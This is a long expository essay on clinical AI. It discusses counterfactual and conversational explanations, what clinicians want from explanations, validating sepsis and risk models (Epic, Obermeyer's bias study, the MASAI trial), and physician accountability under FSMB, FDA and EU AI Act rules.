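minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0.30

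where x is the patient's actual data, f is the model and d measures how far apart two sets of inputs are. Somebody has to choose d, and the choice isn't obvious. It has to settle, for example, whether 16 units of blood pressure are a bigger change than six breaths a minute. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, point out that different choices produce different explanations. One clinician they interviewed objected that a counterfactual describes another patient, and asked why he should look at that one out of endless others.

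A counterfactual also describes what would change the model's output, which may not be what would make the patient better. A drug that raised the woman's blood pressure to 104 would stop the alert, but it would not cure the infection that had lowered the pressure.

Counterfactuals are easier to use when the affected person can change the inputs. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems, including five bank employees and six physicians. The bank employees had to tell customers about loan decisions that a system had made, and wanted to know which changes would turn a refusal into an approval so they could advise them. A patient who receives a warning about her age and blood pressure has fewer options, because she can't change her age.

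### From an unexpected alert to a decision

Suppose the 82-year-old had a hip operation two days ago and looked well an hour ago. Her physician does not expect an alert, so she asks the system why it sounded. The patient's recorded breathing rate of 30 breaths a minute contributed most to the prediction. The physician goes to the bedside and counts 16. She asks the system what the risk would be at that rate, and the prediction falls to 15%. She rejects the alert and corrects the record.

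If she counts 30 herself, the alert is based on a real finding. She then asks why the risk is high now when it was low in the morning. The system compares the two predictions and shows that most of the rise comes from a drop in blood pressure from 118 to 88. Fast breathing after surgery might be due to pain, but together with falling blood pressure it could mean sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She examines the patient, orders blood tests and starts treatment.

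The answers may also leave the physician unsure. Perhaps the patient has severe lung disease and has breathed fast for years. The physician asks what data the model was trained on and learns from the documentation that its developers excluded patients with this disease. The score is poor evidence either way, but the drop in blood pressure still worries her. She calls the intensive care team for a second opinion and tells them why she doubts the score.

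The explanation helped her mainly because it cited a breathing rate, an earlier reading and a list of excluded patients, all of which she could check without the system. The exchange would not have helped her if the alert had been based on measurements she did not recognise.

### Questions in ordinary language

The physician in this example needs several methods, and few physicians know which one to use for which question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. Users of their program, TalkToModel, type a question in their own words. A language model translates it into a formal command, such as "lower this patient's body mass index by five and predict again". Ordinary software then runs the command on the model being examined and puts the result into a sentence.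 The user can ask a follow-up question about the same patient or group.

In a trial on a disease prediction task, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over a system with menus and buttons. This measures their preference and does not show that they made better decisions. One safety advantage of the design is that the language model doesn't invent the reasons. However, if it misinterprets a question, it may return a correct answer to a different one.

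A large language model can also write the explanation itself. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue for using such explanations alongside existing methods. They think a list such as "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08" does not tell a clinician why a new dose makes medical sense. They propose systems that adapt their explanations to the user's training and bring in medical knowledge. They base this proposal on fieldwork with six nursing staff in German home care and interviews with six AI experts.

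Such a system would answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?", and a physician needs to know which question is being answered. If the pneumonia network had rated an asthmatic patient as low risk, a language model explaining the score could have written a persuasive paragraph about her young age and normal temperature, even though the score was low mainly because of her asthma. Meske and colleagues recognise that designers must ensure such explanations are faithful, and experiments are needed to determine whether current ones are.

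### Evidence for and against the expert's own ideas

Miller later argued in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that a recommendation with reasons attached prompts the expert to accept or reject it, and does little to support her own reasoning. He proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the expert names the possibilities she is considering. The system then presents the evidence for and against each one and leaves the conclusion to her.

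A physician with a breathless patient might name pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung as possible causes. The system could show that fever favours pneumonia, a clear X-ray counts against it, and recent surgery favours a clot. One way to measure the evidence is to compare how common a finding is in patients with and without the condition. If 60% of breathless patients with pneumonia have a fever, and 15% of those without pneumonia do, a fever multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. A finding four times as common in patients without pneumonia divides the odds by four.

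This is close to how physicians already work through a list of possible diagnoses, and it lets them use what they know about the patient from the start. But as with the hidden asthma pattern, the expert has to think of the right question first. If the patient has heart failure and nobody names it, good evidence about pneumonia and clots will not help her much. The system could suggest further diagnoses, which Schoonderwoerd and colleagues include on their list, but then it would partly be making recommendations again. The method also doesn't correct bad data, so evidence drawn from the pneumonia records would still have made asthma look like a reason to send the patient home.

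### What experts ask for

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia about what they would want from explanations. The researchers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to the alert.

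Twelve of the 14 saw such an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and consider the explanation alongside everything else they knew. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Being told that a long hospital stay raises the risk was of little use to them, because they already knew that. They preferred to see how breathing or blood pressure had changed over time, and a few wanted the system to name a likely cause, such as sepsis. Explanations seemed more useful to them in complicated cases than in routine decisions such as allocating beds.

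Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians two explanation methods that gave different factors for the same patient. The disagreement bothered them less than one might expect. They cared more about whether the alert was right, and they would examine the patient anyway. But every alert in the exercise was right, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would respond to a convincing explanation of a false alarm.

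Thirteen clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy had more trouble with an explanation for a tool still in development. The tool is meant to detect cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can kill people with cancer, before symptoms appear. Seven clinicians called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. Interviewers then showed them a SHAP attribution for an imaginary patient. It listed measurements of muscles, fat and organs that software had taken from a scan. Most recognised at least some of the measurements' names, but ten said they could not use the list to judge whether the tool's alert was valid. The two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with these scans.

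So the tool's explanation was useful to specialists who have little direct contact with patients, but not to the cancer and palliative care physicians who would have to discuss the result with those patients. One clinician had wanted an explanation so she could check whether she had typed in the wrong weight. She could make that check for a familiar input like weight, but not for the fat content of a muscle she never measures. When developers choose the inputs for a system they want physicians to question, they therefore have to consider which physicians will be questioning it.

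Röber and colleagues had 11 Dutch clinicians compare a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of weighted rules. The clinicians tended to prefer the chart because they could take it in at a glance, though this also made some suspicious, and one asked whether it was really that simple. The group found counterfactuals slower to understand but more informative. Rules gave them a sense of control, but two clinicians thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot. About half the group brought up the model's background unprompted, including its training data and how its developers had validated it.

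The eight Dutch clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed also wanted information about the system as a whole, which they could not get by questioning a single prediction. They wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data, and which patients the developers had excluded. Several found AUC hard to apply and would have preferred to see false positives and false negatives, since a model with a high AUC can still make too many errors of the kind that matters for a particular decision.

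All of these groups were small, and some were made up of volunteers who may have been unusually interested in AI. Many of the clinicians judged mock-ups, so their answers are better evidence of what they can understand than of what would help them in practice.

### Experts and trainees

The physicians Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted different amounts of explanation depending on their experience. Experts wanted brief signals that would support or challenge a judgement they had already formed. Less experienced physicians needed fuller reasons they could learn from, but the existing tools showed everyone the same thing. One radiologist wanted a warning when thick image slices or an unusual angle might limit the system's search for a bleed. He sketched separate designs for experts and trainees. Another physician recalled that the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training,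 so she learned to use them only after developing her own judgement by other means.

The interviews include only six physicians, but the Australian clinicians also expected junior staff to benefit more. A senior physician who reads "breathing +16" can often tell whether it fits the patient. A trainee may want a full page of reasons because she cannot yet tell, but her inexperience also means she may not notice when the page is wrong. Some clinicians in Röber and colleagues' interviews worried that younger colleagues who grow up with these systems would be less critical of them.

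### Whether there is time to ask

The most practical objection is that asking questions takes time. An intensive care doctor told Rahman and colleagues that an explanation that took long to read could distract from the patient. Many of the Dutch clinicians said they or their coworkers had no time to read up on a model. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews earlier research and reports that experts often find explanations frustrating and unhelpful, and so ignore them.

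The usual reply is that the system should show its output first and give reasons only on request. The Dutch clinicians liked this arrangement, with a short summary on the screen and details for anyone who wants them. Simkute proposes fitting explanations to the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. An air traffic controller warned about two converging aircraft may have to act at once and ask questions afterwards. Physicians planning cancer treatment can often take longer.

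This saves time, but it works only if someone wants to ask. According to Rahman and colleagues, senior clinicians would look at an explanation mainly when the output differed from what they expected. A physician who makes the same mistake as the system has no such reason to look. When the system misses a patient, there may be no alert to question. A low risk for a patient with asthma would surprise most doctors, but they might not question a slightly lower risk for someone with a history of chest pain. The researchers on the pneumonia project also missed that effect.

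The system may therefore have to show some information without being asked. The AI experts in Mingels and colleagues' interviews suggested showing a pop-up warning when a patient is outside the model's intended group, or blocking the prediction. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, and one pointed out that a patient of 72 may be fitter than her age suggests, so a strict age limit would make little sense. Others expected that busy colleagues would soon stop reading the pop-ups.

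## Test the system and do without explanations

Physicians act on blood tests every day without asking how the laboratory's machine works. They rely on studies that measured how often the test is right. Some philosophers and physicians would treat opaque AI the same way. In their view, a hospital with strong evidence from system validation doesn't also need an explanation of each output.

### Why good results might be enough

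The philosopher Alex London makes the best-known argument for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He is replying to people who think a medical system must be accurate and also justify its advice from knowledge of what causes what in the body. London points out that physicians often cannot give such a justification either. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder.

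A convincing rationale can also mislead. In the 1980s, physicians gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. A randomised trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

If drugs are the standard, a hospital should want evidence that patients do better when physicians use the system. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, whereas a good AUC, which the pneumonia network had, shows only that a system's predictions match the records well.

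Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in trusting their eyesight, for example, even if they know nothing about optics. Durán and Jongsma apply this to computers and list four signs that a system is reliable: its developers have checked the software and compared its results with known cases, the results hold up when conditions vary, similar methods have a good record, and experts have judged the work sound.

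A physician may be justified in believing a reliable system's estimate that a patient will die within months, but the physician and the patient still have to decide whether to continue treatment.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommend thorough validation instead of relying on explanations of individual decisions. They accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults in a system, but deny that current ones can show whether a single decision is sound. For example, a heat map may show that one part of a lung strongly affected the output, but not whether the system responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant in the same place. A radiologist is likely to assume that it responded to whatever she would have looked for.

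### Human experts are opaque too

Some philosophers suspect a double standard in demanding explanations from AI, since people rarely demand a full account of how another person reached a judgement. Others reply that AI should meet a higher standard. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) thinks both sides have chosen the wrong comparison. People expect understandable reasons from an ordinary person but not from an expert. A family leaves home because meteorologists forecast a hurricane, although nobody in the family could follow the calculations. A patient would need something like a medical degree to follow her doctor's reasoning completely. Ross considers it reasonable and ethical to defer to experts in such cases, and believes people could sometimes defer to opaque AI on similar terms.

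The comparison works better for patients than for physicians. A patient who cannot follow her doctor's reasoning knows that other doctors can, and that they examined him before he was allowed to practise. Not even the people who built the pneumonia network could follow its reasoning. Good tests therefore have to replace the scrutiny that a human expert gets from colleagues.

The legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want regulators to put more weight on validation, which several governments already require for some systems. They worry that people will trust an inaccurate system because its explanations are clear. But they also warn developers not to use good test results to excuse opacity, and would require them to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable. The review of 34 publications on medical AI, *On the practical, ethical, and legal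 necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, also takes a middle position. It finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act on their own, but not for every medical system that lacks explanations.

### Deciding what counts as the right answer

Developers usually begin validation by testing the system on held-out data, past cases that they did not use to train it. Otherwise, the system could score well by memorising the answers. The developers then measure its sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

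First, domain experts have to decide which patients had the condition. This is their most important job at this stage, and it can be difficult. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, for example, and official definitions combine signs of infection and organ damage in different ways. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits under one definition and 1.2% under another. The model's predictions were identical each time, but its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

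A harmful system can pass a test if the reference answer is badly chosen. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The model behind the score used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An industry evaluation of the ten most widely used scores also measured accuracy by cost.

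But the programme was meant for ill patients, and Obermeyer's team had the medical records to check whether the score identified them. At the score where patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than care for a White patient with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that choosing equally ill patients regardless of race would raise the Black share of those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

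The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted chronic conditions, compared with 14.1% when a model predicted cost. According to the news site Inverse, the researchers worked with the score's developer on a version aimed at health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

A further test exposed the fault without anyone explaining any patient's score. But the test was possible only because the researchers questioned the original reference answer and had data on a better one. A clinician who was told at the design stage that the score would predict spending could have raised the same objection years earlier.

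### Why most alarms can be false

Sensitivity and specificity can both look good while most of a system's alarms are wrong. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have the condition. The system flags 90 of the 100 patients who have it. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900, which makes 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general:

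share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of patients who have the condition. The same system looks very different when the condition is more common:

| Patients with the condition | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 600 | 86% |

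In every row, an alarm multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by nine, but a very small chance is still small after that increase. If the developers raised the specificity to 99%, the hospital in the first row would get 99 false alarms instead of 990, and nearly half of its alarms would be right.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. It may be worth sending a nurse to look at 12 patients to find one who is seriously ill, but it would be hard to justify giving all 12 a risky treatment. Domain experts must make this judgement when they choose the score at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more seriously ill patients but also produces more false alarms, and staff may stop responding if there are too many false alarms.

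### Testing at other hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they keep records, so a system that works in one may fail in another. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83.

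Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model missed 1,709 of these patients, or 67%, even though it flagged 18% of all patients in hospital. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whose physicians had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

The reference answer was again part of the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, but hospitals wanted help with the cases they were missing. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that his team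 and Epic defined sepsis and its timing differently, and did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits across four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it did better at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis patients, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with between 7% and 14% for the first version.

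The new version still produces many false alarms. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it did not flag 96% of patients without sepsis, but sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of the visits, so about four in five flagged patients did not have it. If every alert is counted instead of every patient, staff at the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The results also leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis.

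To catch 60% of sepsis patients, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

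The two versions also complicate the argument for readable models. The first is a form of logistic regression, which an expert could have read if Epic had published it. The second combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow. The second version predicts better, but it also has a better definition of sepsis and local tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that the added complexity was responsible.

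### Running the system silently

Next, a hospital can run the system on its current patients without showing anyone the output. Dutta and colleagues did this with the second sepsis model at nine hospitals in and around Boston. For almost six months, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores where clinicians could not see them.

Keeping alerts silent during testing matters because an alert can change the outcome it predicts. Some definitions of sepsis require that a physician has ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts the physician to order them, it may then be counted as correct. And if an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, it may look like a false alarm even though it was useful.

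Silent running can also show whether clinicians learn anything new from a system. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 using the definition of sepsis the model was trained on. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis. It did not fall when they used the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off. Some of the model's apparent performance may therefore have come from patients clinicians were already worried about.

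### Comparing the system with experts

Accuracy alone does not show whether a system improves on what experts already do. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared when the model first issued an alert with when clinicians first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis. Among the patients the model caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the hospital. That would leave time to act, but their study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

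Comparison is harder when a large language model answers an open question, because there may be many good answers. Experts can write a scoring rubric, a list of what a good answer should and should not contain. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions like those that come up in their work. For each question, they listed 10 to 30 criteria and weighted each one from −10 to 10. A second expert reviewed and edited the work.

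A medical rubric could work the same way. Suppose a person asks about sudden breathlessness after a long flight. An answer might earn nine points for telling him to get emergency care and four for mentioning a blood clot in the lung, and lose eight for suggesting that he wait until morning. An answer that tells him to get emergency care but doesn't mention a clot scores 9 out of 13, or 0.69. If it also suggests that he wait until morning, it scores 1 out of 13.

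Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts to check the criteria, and the experts agreed with 93.9% of them. Experts agreed with each other less about whether a particular answer met the criteria, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The best language models used as graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers also picked out the half of the questions on which the systems did worst. The best systems of 2025 scored about 0.5 on the full set but less than 0.4 on these hard questions, so an average over easier questions would have made them look better.

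Hard cases written by experts could have exposed the asthma error that testing on the old records could not reveal. If physicians had written cases of asthmatic patients with pneumonia and marked each patient as needing a hospital bed, the network would probably have gotten those cases wrong. But the physicians would have had to think of including asthma.

### A randomised trial: breast cancer screening in Sweden

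A randomised trial measures what happens to people when experts use the system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared two ways of screening women for breast cancer. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

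The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports that the trial included 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases and 93 cases. The news site ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence that screening with AI is no worse than it does for a reduction in interval cancers.

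The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and the radiologists had fewer mammograms to read. These figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Some of the extra cancers may have been too slow-growing to ever cause harm. However, the AI group also had fewer of the larger and more aggressive interval cancers, which suggests that finding some of the others early mattered.

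The trial is good evidence for testing an opaque system before relying on it, but weaker evidence for doing without explanations. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the marks showed her where to look. The researchers did not compare radiologists who received the marks with those who received only a score.

### When an average hides the patient

A system that does well on average can do badly for a particular kind of patient. In the Boston results, about two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and these patients are usually easy to tell from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital, the model's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits.

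Supporters of testing reply that researchers should report results for separate groups, as Dutta and colleagues did. This works for large groups, but only one of the 1,397 patients admitted through the maternity service had sepsis, so nobody could measure how many sepsis cases the model would catch among such patients. An 82-year-old whose lung disease makes her breathe fast may not belong to any group large enough to test.

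Another reply is that drug trials also produce averages, and physicians still use them to treat individuals. But a physician who knows that the kidneys remove a drug from the body can reduce the dose for a patient with kidney disease. An opaque score gives her no similar basis for adjusting treatment. Ghassemi and her co-authors would answer that current explanations don't give the physician a sound basis either. Whether that is true depends on how faithful the explanations are to the system.

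A randomised trial might not have caught the asthma error. If the pneumonia network had improved care for most patients, their better results could have hidden extra deaths among those with asthma, unless the researchers had planned to analyse that group separately. Even then, they would have found the error only after it had harmed patients.

### When the system or the patients change

Test results can also go out of date when a hospital starts to admit different patients, changes its laboratory equipment or installs a new version of the software. They can vary widely from place to place, too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests in which the first Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

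Supporters' answer is to keep testing. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the model's accuracy every week and found no decline over the study period. During normal use, clinicians would also need to review missed cases and false alarms, and decide when to change the threshold or switch the system off. Agyei warns that hospitals do not always make anyone responsible for this.

Monitoring a system in use is less reliable than running it silently, because clinicians can see the alerts and act on them. Wong, Currey and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution. They checked whether recorded sepsis rates had changed after the new model arrived and found no significant difference. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

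## Keep a qualified person answerable for each decision

A hospital that tests a system well knows roughly how often the system will be wrong, but someone still has to decide what happens to each patient and answer for that decision when the system is wrong. Many regulators and professional bodies want that person to be qualified, however good the test results are. According to ACP's *Quick Look*, a summary of the American College of Physicians' 2024 policy, AI should complement physicians' decisions, not replace them.

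One reason to keep a physician answerable for each decision is that she can do things software cannot. She can notice facts that never reach the system, such as that the patient lives alone, and she can reject its advice. If she decides badly, a medical board can take away her licence and a court can order her to pay damages. The patient can also ask her to explain her decision. The threat of a penalty gives her a reason to check the advice before she acts on it, although it does not make her any better at checking.

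People who hold this view can still welcome readable models, explanations and testing. If a system started to outperform physicians, they would want a physician to keep making each decision and answering for it, whereas someone who cares only about results might let the system decide alone.

### What medical boards expect of physicians

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the US state boards that license and discipline physicians. It set out its position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The policy is not binding, but the legal news service JD Supra points out that it comes from the agencies with authority over physicians who use AI.

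In FSMB's view, a physician is ultimately responsible for how she uses AI, and boards should hold her accountable for any harm. Boards should also examine tools more closely when they come closer to practising medicine, so a program that proposes treatments deserves more attention than one that books appointments.

The physician needs her own reason for following the AI's advice or departing from it. If she follows it without one, her care may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from it, she should write down why and be ready to defend herself if the patient comes to harm. FSMB adds that her reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care.

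That condition could push physicians towards agreeing with the system. Suppose it recommends sending a patient home, and the physician has a slight worry she can't easily put into words. She has to write a defence of her decision if she admits him, but only has to record a few findings that fit the advice if she sends him home. FSMB also treats unthinking agreement as a breach of duty, but such agreement is hard to recognise in a patient's notes.

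FSMB does not want boards to ban opaque systems outright, because such systems may greatly benefit patients. It accepts that a physician may be unable to explain step by step how a system reached its advice. But it expects her to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached it, and to explain why following or ignoring the advice met the standard of care.

A clinician can usually explain her own decision by pointing to her examination and the test results. Explaining the system's score is harder, because a plausible explanation may leave out the real cause of a low score, such as the patient's asthma in the case of the pneumonia network.

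FSMB also says physicians should tell patients when and how they use AI. Before a patient consents to treatment, the physician must be able to independently explain the diagnosis and the options. An AI-written list of risks and benefits is not enough.

FSMB asks hospitals and developers to do some of the work. Whoever selects a tool should teach physicians about it, show them reports of its performance and review it regularly. Developers should design tools that a medical board can audit, so that the board can judge whether a physician who relied on one fell short. However, the boards regulate only the people they license, so they can discipline a physician who used a bad tool but not the company that made it.

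### When a physician's review can replace the regulator's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
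2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion deals with opacity. The FDA explains how it interprets all four criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued a version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the law another way.

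Software that fails a criterion is still legal but counts as a device, so its maker may have to convince FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. The exemption therefore lets a professional's review replace the regulator's. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify, since no professional reviews the advice before the patient acts on it. A program that reads scans doesn't qualify either, no matter how clearly its output is explained, because it analyses an image.

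To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers disclose several kinds of information. For a system like the pneumonia network, a physician might see something like this:

| What FDA recommends disclosing | What the physician might read |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, users and patients | "For physicians deciding whether to admit a patient with pneumonia" |
| The inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be | A list of the 46 inputs, with instructions such as how recent a blood test must be |
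| How the developers built and tested the software | The type of model, the mix of patients in the training data and the results of clinical studies |
| Facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | "Asthma recorded. Chest X-ray result missing." |

FDA wants these disclosures in plain language, with the information that matters most to the decision first. It asks for the same disclosures even when the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret.

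A physician could read all of this and still not realise that asthma had lowered the patient's score. FDA comes closer to addressing this problem when it adds that physicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to a particular patient. One of its examples, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling makes its purpose clear, and physicians have time to consider its advice.

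The program still fails the fourth criterion. It doesn't adequately disclose which facts it takes from a patient's records, or give enough detail about the training and test data for a physician to judge whether the results apply to her patients. It also gives her no information about the key variables behind each recommendation.

FDA would accept a program that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies if it gives the physician the full reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient. She could then read those studies and reach her own view. A neural network trained on hospital records comes with no such studies. Its developers could use feature attribution to list the key variables, but FDA describes no test of whether that list accurately reflects the model. The law firm Covington notes that the agency does not directly address how AI products could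 meet the criteria.

FDA also relaxed its approach to single recommendations in January 2026. It had previously wanted exempt software to offer a list of options. Now it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to add bad options just to make a list. But a physician who sees one answer has less reason to consider alternatives, and Covington notes that FDA does not explain how to decide when only one is appropriate.

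### Decisions that leave no time for review

The 2022 version of the guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which concerns supporting a professional. Critics objected that the law does not mention urgency in that criterion. The 2026 version moves this limit to the fourth criterion, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to independently review the basis of a recommendation.

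The FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion as well. It reasons that people rely more on a machine when they have no time to consider anything else. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

The move changed FDA's reasoning more than the result. Covington considers FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged. Another law firm, Cooley, writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the analysis of time-critical software is spread over the third and fourth criteria. FDA's examples support this, since the agency often rejects an urgent tool under both.

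These examples also show roughly which programs FDA regulates. It does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as smoking and blood pressure. If the same program predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. A sepsis alarm is also a device, and the alerts Wong and colleagues tested seem to fit that description.

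Cooley calls the point controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and because FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. One old article is weak support for a rule that affects so many products, although newer experiments have also found that reviewers miss many of a system's errors. Covington finds no clear definition of urgency in the guidance, so developers have to guess which decisions count as urgent.

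### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, usually their developers, and on the organisations that use them. Under Article 13, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Its instructions for users must include the system's accuracy and the circumstances in which it may endanger people. The article does not require the kind of readable model that Rudin wants.

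Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of.

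These rules make oversight possible, but overseers might still miss most of a system's errors even if the provider supplies a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

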